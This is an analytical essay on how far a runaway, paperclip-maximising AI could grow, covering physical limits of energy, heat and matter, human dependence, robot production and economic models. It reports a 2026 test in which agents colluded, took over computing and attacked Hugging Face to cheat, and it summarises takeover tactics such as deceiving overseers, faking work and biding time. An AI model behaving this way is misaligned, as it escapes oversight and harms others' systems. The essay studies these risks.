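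The most detailed outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were exchanging messages through shared software storage. About 700 of them later joined the attack. By then the agents had also taken over an outside computing environment that gave them freer internet access.

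Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked to Hugging Face's data for a way to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, the agents were wrong about the scorer and could have got perfect scores by handing in the codes.

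The evidence for an instrumental motive is much better here than in ROME's case, because the agents wrote down why they wanted access. They knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. But access was useful to them only for passing the test. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. An AI that wanted computing power for its own sake, or for almost any later purpose, would have had a reason to keep going.

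Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd if each agent was pursuing only its own score. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training may have taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents had also used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite. Training may therefore have rewarded some of this behaviour before the test began. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover that question, but The Decoder reports that it is one of those METR wants independent investigators to answer after incidents like this.

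The test itself contributed a lot to the attack. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and the agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. The impossible tasks explain the agents' motive, but the agents really did enter another company's systems, so the attack wasn't an artefact of scoring.

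Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though some of the attackers were copies of that model. They caught several errors in the model's analysis and expect that others remain.

Rerunning the test with only solvable tasks, and telling the agents exactly how the scorer works, could show why they attacked other systems. If the agents stopped doing so, the original attack was probably a means of passing the test. If they kept collecting passwords and computing power when they had nothing left to gain from cheating, that would suggest either a habit from training or a wider instrumental goal, and testing earlier versions of the model could help show which. OpenAI said the main model was no longer available even to its own researchers, so nobody could run this experiment at the time of the investigation.

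## How much energy and matter is there, and when would it run out?

The AI agents in these incidents and experiments took things like credits, passwords and computing time. A runaway AI that kept doubling its use of resources would eventually reach physical limits, even if nobody opposed it. The time it took to reach them would depend much more on how quickly its use doubled than on how much energy and matter there is.

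### The energy budget

The world's total energy supply in 2025 was more than 600 exajoules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts (a watt is one joule per second). Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 9,000 times as much. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in total, 20 trillion times the world's energy supply, and nearly all of it misses the Earth.

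Energy use would have to double about 13 times to match the sunlight reaching the Earth, and about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output.

| Energy use doubles every | Years to match sunlight reaching the Earth | Years to match the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | 540 | 1,800 |
| 29 years | 380 | 1,300 |
| 5 years | 66 | 220 |
| 1 year | 13 | 44 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The first row continues the 1.7% growth of 2025, and the second continues the long-run average. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* notes that energy use has risen sixfold since the Energy Institute's review first appeared, 75 editions ago. Growth at the rates in the faster rows would probably require factories that build more factories with hardly any human labour, which nobody has yet.

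A larger supply would make little difference to how soon an AI would run out. If the Sun were a thousand times brighter, the AI would only have to double its energy use ten more times to use all of the light.

Sunlight limits how fast an AI can use energy, but it will last for billions of years. Coal would run out much sooner. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates that all the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits, contains 1–2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon. Burning it would meet the world's present energy use for roughly 550 to 1,100 years. If energy use doubled every year, the coal would last nine or ten years.

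### How many paperclips?

The world made 1.85 billion tonnes of steel in 2025, as Jardim (2026) reports in *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025*. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, and roughly a third of it is iron. If each paperclip weighs a gram:

| Material | Number of paperclips |
|---|---|
| One year's steel | 1.85 × 10¹⁵ |
| All the Earth's iron | about 2 × 10²⁷ |
| The whole Earth | about 6 × 10²⁷ |

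At the 2025 rate of steel production, using up the Earth's iron would take about a trillion years. If output doubled every year, it would take 40 years. At that growth rate, an AI that could also make paperclips from the rest of the planet would gain less than two years.

But energy would run short long before iron. Steelmakers use 20.95 billion joules per tonne, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026*, based on companies that make about half the world's steel. That is about 21,000 joules per paperclip. All the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 140,000 times the present steel output, and at that rate the Earth's iron would last about seven million years.

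Most of the Earth's iron is in its core, under 2,900 km of rock. To get all of it, an AI would have to take the planet apart, which means lifting nearly everything against gravity. This needs about 2.2 × 10³² joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in 40 million years, or as much as the Sun emits in all directions in a week. An AI could therefore hardly turn the whole planet into paperclips without first collecting a lot of energy in space.

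The AI's machines would need other elements too, and which one runs short depends on what it builds. Freitas compared published designs for microscopic robots with the composition of living things and rocks. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to the robots' needs, and waiting for it could slow their self-copying by a factor of up to 41. The factor could be up to 26 for fluorine and 19 for nitrogen, although he thinks designers could probably avoid most of that slowdown by choosing different materials.

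Shortages like these would mostly slow the AI down. Even rare elements exist in huge quantities at low concentrations, and an AI with plenty of energy could process poorer and poorer ore.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy used on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a body's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy it must radiate each second.

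The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. It sheds this at an average radiating temperature of about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. (The surface is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.) If people or machines release extra heat equal to a fraction *h* of the absorbed sunlight, the radiating temperature becomes

255 × (1 + *h*)^¼

| Extra heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with present energy use | Doublings from today | Warming |
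|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | the same | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 1% | about 60 times | 6 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | about 600 times | 9 | 6 °C |
| 100% | about 6,000 times | 13 | 48 °C |

Today's waste heat is trivial, and greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the present global warming. The surface would probably warm by more than the table shows, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

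The fourth root keeps the warming small at first, but exponential growth in energy use soon makes it large. An AI that doubled its energy use every year would take six years to warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C. Three or four years later the warming would reach 6 °C, which would be catastrophic for farming, and after another three or four it would kill almost everyone. The AI's energy use would still be more than 30 doublings short of the Sun's output.

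Machines can stand much more heat than people. If the AI's equipment still worked at 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), the Earth could shed about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is 20 doublings from today. Heat therefore limits how large an AI can grow on Earth, but the limit may be far beyond what people could survive.

Coal, oil and gas add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. They still supply 86% of the world's primary energy, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. Nuclear fission and fusion also add heat, as does sunlight that satellites collect and beam down, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth. Wind turbines, dams and solar panels on the ground add little heat because they mainly use energy that the Earth has already absorbed and would have turned into heat anyway,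 though dark panels on pale desert add more.

An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by using only the sunlight that falls on the planet. But then it would compete with crops and forests for light, and if the AI took it all, people would starve.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic self-copying robots might turn every living thing into more robots, a scenario known as "grey goo". Freitas, who was writing about these robots rather than AI, later calculated how quickly this could happen.

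His smallest plausible robot has about 70 million atoms and needs about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else limited them, the descendants of one robot could use up the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. But they would first have to reach that carbon, and robots drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to spread around the world. Releasing them at a million sites would reduce this to 40 minutes.

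Heat slows the robots down much more. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 million joules. He estimates that they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they kept global warming below about 4 °C, roughly the level at which he thought people would notice the warming immediately. Growth is exponential only at the start. In an example that allows more warming, heat limits growth once the robots' mass reaches 0.001% of the biosphere's, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

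The 20 months is a rough figure. Freitas's table gives almost that long for the last doubling alone, and he writes elsewhere that the whole heat-limited phase takes about twice as long. The heat per kilogram is a bigger uncertainty. Drexler thinks it could in theory be a thousand times lower, which would cut the last doubling to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and he expected early robots to be no more efficient than living cells. That is a reasonable guess if human engineers design the robots, but it is less reassuring if a superintelligence does.

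Freitas also considered robots that don't eat living things. Rock contains very little usable energy, so robots made from it would have to run on sunlight. He estimated that they would need at least 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre of all the continents. Robots floating in the air would stop multiplying exponentially once they blocked one another's light. In his example, a single robot's descendants could reach that point in two days if the wind spread them fast enough, blocking out the sky only three and a half hours after they had blocked 1% of the light.

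Freitas concluded that all these scenarios would give people enough warning to respond. The warning helps only if someone is watching for it and has defences ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his later book with Ralph Merkle, says that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for adding numbers to a debate full of generalities, but had some concerns. Yudkowsky objected that the attacks in Freitas's paper weren't devious enough for a real arms race. He expected nanotechnology to produce better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons well before anything could consume the biosphere. He also argued that even if Freitas was right in every detail, there might be no safe path to the technology. A runaway AI could likewise kill people with ordinary weapons long before its waste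 heat mattered.

### Taking Mercury apart

An AI would have to collect energy and shed heat in space to grow beyond what the Earth can support. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humans might do this. They used what they call exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics allows without claiming to know when anyone could build it. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature and automate any task.

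Their plan is to surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors in orbit. A later review, Smith (2022), in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, also prefers a swarm to a solid shell. Armstrong and Sandberg would build theirs from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to about 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They make five assumptions about the work:

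1. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable energy.
3. A tenth of that energy goes into launching material from the planet.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of collectors can provide the energy to launch enough material in five years for about 680 square kilometres more. The new collectors send energy back to Mercury to launch more material. The energy supply doubles about every seven months on average, and Mercury is used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

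The plan's main problem is again heat. In theory, lifting all of Mercury's matter out of its own gravity takes only as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 80 minutes. But if all of the Sun's output went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, as the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin.

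The post assumes that launching each load releases as much heat as the energy used to lift it. If the launch equipment could work at 4,000 kelvin, the heat limit alone would make the job take about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin, roughly where Mercury's rock and iron melt, it would take about 850 years, and at 1,000 kelvin more than 13,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, which would mean more waste heat and longer times.

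Lighter collectors would avoid most of this problem. If they were a hundred times lighter, the AI would need only about 1% of Mercury and a sixtieth of the energy, which would reduce the 850 years to about 14. It could also mine asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but that could be nearly enough for such light collectors. The 31-year schedule is hard to believe for the plan as written, but heat doesn't seem to rule out a swarm.

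A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would also block the Earth's sunlight unless the AI left a gap. The AI would lose less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output by leaving one.

### Six hours to reach other galaxies

The six hours in the paper's title are the time a finished swarm would need to supply the energy for launching probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. The journeys would take billions of years. In this version, the probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes at launch, most of it fusion fuel for braking, and carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.

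The result depends heavily on the machine's assumed mass of 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a conservative design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output. A human government would not consider a project that long, but an AI that valued paperclips equally at any date would have little reason to mind the delay.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe. They calculate that an AI or civilisation would have to send about 31 probes to each of the most distant reachable galaxies to expect one to arrive. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous particles, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They accept that travel beyond our small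 group of galaxies would then be problematic.

The expansion of the universe sets a firmer limit, because distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach about four billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, and about 116 million at half the speed of light.

If expansion is this easy, it is odd that no one seems to have done it already. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that we see no aliens because exponential growth isn't sustainable for any intelligent civilisation. The same limit might also constrain a runaway AI, but the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence for it, since there may be none near enough to see. Armstrong and Sandberg also point out that an explanation based on aliens' behaviour would have to hold for every civilisation in millions of galaxies, including any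 small group that wanted to expand.

They admit that a human society is unlikely to devote itself to one project like this, but argue that it wouldn't need to, because a rich enough civilisation could launch the probes with spare energy. A paperclip maximiser, unlike a human society, would be single-minded.

### Speed, extent and harm

Physics limits how far a runaway AI could grow. On Earth the limit is how much heat the planet can shed, and in the solar system it is the Sun's output and the mass of the planets. Further out, it is the expansion of the universe and perhaps dust. But people would be in danger well before an AI reached any of these limits.

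The AI can grow only as fast as it can build factories, gather scarce elements and cool its machinery. These limits could easily stretch its growth from decades to millennia, and people might use the extra time to stop it. Nobody can calculate its growth rate from the supply of energy and matter alone, because that rate depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

None of the physical limits protects people directly. A limit that kept an AI on Earth might make things worse for them, since the AI would have nowhere else to collect energy or shed heat. In a little over nine years, an AI that doubled its energy use every year would be releasing heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If it could then move into space and keep up that pace, it would be using all of the Sun's output after almost 35 more years.

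## Could shortages and human demand hold back an AI that still depends on people?

Long before it reached any physical limit, a runaway AI would need electricity from a power company, chips from a factory and technicians to replace parts that fail. People control nearly all of these resources and have other uses for them. While they do, they can slow the AI down, and it has a reason to keep at least some of them alive. How long this would protect people depends on how soon machines could take over the work.

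### Outbidding, refusing and switching off

Competition is most likely to constrain an AI while it still depends on people. Other customers can outbid it for what it needs, suppliers can refuse to deal with it, and whoever runs its computers can switch them off.

Other companies can slow an escaped AI by bidding up the price of what it needs, even if they don't know it exists. Suppose the AI rents computers, and every dollar it spends on them brings in $1.10 a month later. If it reinvests everything, its money doubles in a little over seven months. If demand from other companies pushes the rent up by 5%, each dollar brings in only about $1.05, and the AI's money takes 15 months to double. If the rent rises by 10%, the AI breaks even and stops growing.

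But high rents also encourage manufacturers to make more computers, so they constrain the AI less as new factories open. They don't directly constrain an AI that steals computing time, because it pays no rent. Refusal and shutdown don't have these weaknesses, but they work only if people recognise what they are dealing with and can find every copy.

### Who would replace the broken parts?

An AI that could pay for everything would still need people to do the work. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, a LessWrong post, Neyer (2022) argues that this dependence could make it treat people well. He is responding to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model agent strips any region worth more to it as raw material than left intact.

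Neyer objects that the agent in the model knows everything, has no body, and owns resources that never wear out. A real AI would be made of parts that break, and it would have only a rough idea of what those parts depend on. If a processor fails, someone has to replace it, and the spare comes from a factory that needs suppliers and working global trade. An AI that took the wrong resources could therefore destroy something its hardware needed. Neyer concludes that such an AI might be "extremely gentle" to avoid killing itself by accident, and that supporting the people it depends on is probably an instrumental goal too.

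In replies to comments, Neyer also draws on his former job in data-centre reliability at Google, where he learned that it is really hard to get a robot to plug an optical cable back in reliably. A person can do that and also debug software, runs on about 90 watts, and heals without spare parts. He asks why an AI would risk its own destruction to replace a working supply chain with robots made from scarcer materials.

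The 90 watts is only what a human body uses. The world's energy supply is more than 2,000 watts per person, but an AI that wanted people only for their labour could give them far less. Donald Hobson, one of the commenters, also points out that crops capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels, and that people take a long time to train.

Robots may not be expensive either. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. Not counting electricity, repairs and the computer that controls it, the robot pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even at a tenth of human speed, it would do so in about 14 months. Neyer's experience with cables is good evidence that data centres need people now, but much weaker evidence that robots would cost more than people once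 they could do the job.

A paperclip maximiser might not care much about efficiency. Hobson argues that an AI planning to spread through space could accept robots that took ten times as long as people, as long as they were reliable, because even a delay of a million years is short on a cosmic timescale. Such an AI would care more about the risk of failure, and would have to judge whether people were more likely to turn against it than a new supply chain was to break down.

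Richard Ngo, another commenter, thinks Neyer has a good argument against an AI suddenly killing everyone, but not against it gradually automating their work. Neyer largely accepts this and now thinks the AI would try to keep people alive until it had replaced them.

Even that may be too optimistic, since Ngo notes that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people. The AI could also misjudge what it needs. A third commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, imagines an AI that tries to run the whole chip industry more efficiently, gets it wrong and wrecks the economy. If Neyer is right that an AI can't fully know what it depends on, it could make a mistake that starves people and destroys the AI as well.

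### Money, allies and good behaviour

People might refuse to supply a runaway AI, or switch it off. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how a large group of AIs could get around this. The essay assumes the AIs have only roughly human abilities, and it leaves aside whether they would want to do this.

Karnofsky notes that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money from software, research or trading, and use it to rent more computers.

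Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to unplug AIs would make a takeover harder, but he doesn't think it would stop them. AIs could recruit human allies through payment, deception or threats, and those allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. AIs on a company's computers could fake evidence that they were doing the company's work. They could also wait while businesses installed more of them because they were profitable. Karnofsky expects AIs planning a takeover to behave well most of the time, just as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks on the government.

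These tactics work better against people who refuse to cooperate or try to shut the AI down than against shortages. If an AI steals a billion dollars, it can buy chips that someone else would have bought, but the world has no more chips than before. Large purchases might also attract attention. Stealing computing time is already realistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first took over an outside computing environment, though only to pass a test. Holding on to enough stolen computers to run millions of copies of an AI would be much harder.

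Waiting is the most worrying of the tactics because the AI need not commit any crime until the end. An AI that is biding its time does the same useful work as one that means no harm, so people can learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do when it no longer needs them. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its owners may replace it with a newer model or correct its goal, and the longer it depends on people, the more chances they have to do so.

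### How fast could robots build robots?

An AI would have to wait until machines could mine, build and repair everything it needed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group presents as a rough note, describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and giving advice. Better workers, better management and a move from office jobs to manual ones raise physical output about tenfold.
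2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories can make all the machines in the network.
3. Very small machines build other structures, and copy themselves faster because they are small.

The first stage increases the AI's influence over people, but the AI still depends on them. That dependence ends in the second stage, for which Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long robots would take to double in number. Each year, American factories produce goods worth about half as much as their own buildings and equipment, so they could in theory duplicate themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

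The other estimate compares a robot's earnings with its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Including new factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, lengthens this to between one and two years. Cheaper planning and design by AI shortens it to about one year. Forethought estimates that the real-world doubling time would be a few years at first.

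Growth could then accelerate, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. It also estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, about a billion times as many as the humanoid robots produced so far. Getting there takes about 30 doublings. If the growth rate rises in steps, the total time is:

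| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Total time if the first doubling takes 1 year | Total time if the first doubling takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 49 years |

In every row, the first five doublings take at least half of the total time, although they increase the number of robots only 32-fold. A delay at the start, while people still do much of the work, therefore adds far more time than the same percentage delay later.

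The five-year column follows from an objection that one of the authors raises in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*. The estimates assume that the economy uses all its output to build more capacity, but today it reinvests only about 20%. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long. Human demand matters most here, because building houses uses steel that could have gone into robot factories.

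The later doublings are very uncertain. Forethought's most optimistic extrapolation has the number of robots doubling in less than a second, which is impossible for anything that has to build factories. Forethought favours days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader asked why evolution should limit the speed, and the author agreed that it needn't. But he added that it is unclear whether flies have the abilities needed to rebuild a whole economy, and that if they don't, the true limit could be slower.

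Binder reaches a similar initial speed from better data. He uses American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast those industries could expand if machines did all the work. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. If half the output went to people, total output would double every 20 months.

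Those rates apply to an economy that is already automated, and growth would be slower during the transition. In Binder's model, total output takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Investors compete with everyone else for machinery and builders, prices of physical goods rise, and more people may work in factories. So even with AI that can do all human thinking work, which Binder says nobody is close to building, competition would slow the first few doublings.

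### The present shortage of robots

Hardly any of the robots exist yet. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. By one estimate, a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. If robot makers bought all of them, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. The fastest new factories in China take six to nine months to build, while most Western ones take at least two years. Even with enormous government funding in the Second World War, the United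 States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AI that can do human work. The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume people run the factories, and leave out robots that help build robots.

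There are about five billion people of working age. If manufacturers made ten million humanoid robots one year and doubled their output every year, they would make five billion in nine years. But the AI would only have to replace the workers it needs, such as miners, electricians and machinists.

The shortage of reducers limits how fast production can grow, but it doesn't look permanent. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans. Binder doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to stop growth either, because mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even a large rise in its cost would matter little. Oil would run short, but he thinks an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still double about every two years.

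An AI might also replace human workers without using robots. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests designing insects that grow as fast as fruit flies and then merge into larger working bodies. Another reader thinks this would take a superintelligent understanding of biology. The author doubts that insects could merge like that, but grants some chance that small-scale biotechnology or nanotechnology arrives before robots have replaced people. If it does, the AI could stop depending on people with little warning. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long advanced AI would take to develop such physical technologies.

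### Are companies already paperclip maximisers?

Some writers think the paperclip story already describes companies. If they are right, companies are a real example of how a maximiser behaves while it depends on people.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's version of the thought experiment, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that the AI does what every technology startup would like to do, which is grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He says the AI lacks "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too because the market doesn't reward the people in charge for using theirs. He concludes that technologists fear superintelligence because they have imagined it as being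 like themselves.

The technology writer Nicholas Carr casts AI as the paperclip and the people who build it as the maximisers, in an essay that Nielsen quotes in *Is AI the Paperclip?* (2026). Carr asks whether they aren't "madly harvesting the world's resources" for AI, and cites Musk's plan to expand it into space.

Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies to Chiang that a resemblance can't show that the danger is imaginary, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't prove that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Several commenters defend Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism. That is mostly fair, although he does deny that the fears reflect a real threat.

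The comparison with companies works well for an AI that still needs people, and it isn't comforting. Companies depend on workers and customers but often do harm anyway. Chiang's example is Uber, which persuaded drivers with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Slate Star Codex points out that everyone at Facebook knows the value of offline friendship, but the company has no incentive to act on this. People will keep working for an organisation whose effects they dislike if it pays them. They would probably do the same for an AI, especially if they didn't know whom they were working for.

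Carr's version also suggests that shortages may not hold AI back for long. If people expect to profit from AI, a shortage of chips or power leads them to invest in producing more.

The comparison with a company fails once an AI can do without people. A company needs customers to make money, so it can't gain by killing them all, but a paperclip maximiser with its own mines and factories doesn't need to sell anything. Binder makes a similar point about governments. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position.

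### What would make the dependence last?

An AI that depends on people has a reason to end that dependence, and so do businesses that want cheaper labour. Unless something stops them, the dependence mainly slows the AI down. While it lasts, it also gives some protection from harm, but only to people whose work the AI needs, and the AI may treat even them badly.

Dependence on people would limit how far the AI grew only if machines could never do some essential task. Binder considers what happens if people must still do one task in twenty. Workers who lost their other jobs could move to those tasks, and production could grow about twentyfold before it ran out of people. That is fewer than five doublings, whereas energy use would have to double about 13 times to match the sunlight reaching the Earth. A permanent gap in automation would therefore be a serious limit, but it seems implausible.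 Human bodies already do all of these tasks, so machines that do them are physically possible, and Binder expects the last tasks to be automated before production reaches the limit.

People could also choose to keep doing an essential step themselves. Chips seem a better choice than reducers, because they are much harder to make and an AI can't run without them. A rule that only people may operate chip factories would not stop an AI from using the chips it had, but it would make the AI's growth depend on continued human consent. But automation is profitable, and Binder argues that if one country banned it, another would allow it and become vastly richer. He adds that even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, every other country would still have to be policed.

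Such a rule would have to stay in force even when AIs seemed perfectly trustworthy, because an AI waiting for independence would seem trustworthy too. Regulators would do better to watch the supply chain. Neyer suggests that one warning sign would be a sealed data centre where machines do all the repairs and the only outside supply needed is old electronics to recycle. In 2022 he judged that the industry was far from building one.

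## Would markets, rival AIs or the AI's own caution stop it from taking everything?

Once machines could do all of its work, a paperclip maximiser would no longer need people's consent. Economists and computer scientists have suggested other restraints. The AI might decide that the helpers it needed for a takeover were too dangerous to build, a market might make it pay for the harm it does, or rival AIs might hold it in check. These ideas are fairly convincing for an AI that is still weak, but much less so for one that is already stronger than everybody else and has no use for what people produce.

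### The economy as a jungle

In most economic models, people get things by buying them, which doesn't suit an AI that could take what it wanted. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) instead uses a "jungle" economy, an idea borrowed from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Nobody in the jungle has enforceable property rights, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker.

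In the model, people's strengths range from 0 to 1, and each person starts with some resources. The one AI starts with none. By Proposition 1, the AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than the strongest person and could always use more resources. If it ran out of uses for resources before taking them all, people would keep the rest. Today's paperclip factories can't use most kinds of matter, but Gans points out that an AI could invest in technology that can. It would keep investing as long as each unit invested made more than one further unit usable.

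Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is already strong. Gans thinks a newly built paperclip AI would have a strength of 0, because it would have a goal and the ability to learn but no special means of taking things. To become stronger, it would have to spend resources on anything from cleverer bargaining to weapons. Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the AI becomes as strong as possible. The simpler condition is that every small increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses up.

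Suppose resources are spread evenly, so that an AI of strength *s* can take a share *s* of everything. If reaching that strength costs *s*²/4 of the world's resources, the AI has this much left for paperclips:

*s* − *s*²/4

The amount left rises until *s* = 1, so the AI takes everything, uses a quarter of it to become strong and keeps the other three quarters. If reaching strength *s* uses up *s*² instead, the AI does best by stopping at *s* = ½, where it takes half of everything and keeps a quarter of the total. It could still reach *s* = 1 and take everything, but getting there would use up all that it took.

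| Cost of reaching strength *s* | Strength at which the AI stops | Share it takes from people | Share left for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*²/4 | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| *s*²/2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| *s*² | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2*s*² | 0.25 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5*s*² | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |

The cost of power can therefore limit how far the AI expands, but this limit protects only stronger people. When the cost is *s*², the weaker half of humanity loses everything.

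A takeover is also more attractive when valuable resources are poorly defended. If people's holdings rise steadily with their strength, from nothing to twice the average, an AI of strength *s* can take only *s*² of the total. If it uses up *s*² in the process, it breaks even at every strength and has no reason to start. If the pattern is reversed, so that the weakest people own the most and the strongest own nothing, the same AI takes 75% of everything and keeps 50% after using up 25%.

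Each increase in strength also uses up resources the AI has already taken. Gans notes that the AI can begin with nothing only if the first increase requires no resources, and that philosophers usually assume it could persuade people or trade services with them. Needing a lot of resources to start might stop an AI that had none, though probably not one that could earn money by writing software.

Gans follows the original jungle model in assuming that using power consumes no resources once you have it, but real fighting destroys things. In the *s*²/4 example, the AI still reaches maximum strength unless fighting destroys more than half of what it takes. If fighting destroys 80%, the AI stops at a strength of 0.4 and keeps only 4% of the world's resources, though the people it attacked still lose everything.

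The model also excludes coalitions. An AI with a strength of 1.1 can beat every person one at a time, but if strengths add up, two people with a strength of 0.6 each could defeat it together. States and armies are already coalitions, so leaving them out overstates the AI's danger. But an AI could also form a coalition, by recruiting human allies or copying itself.

### The helper it couldn't control

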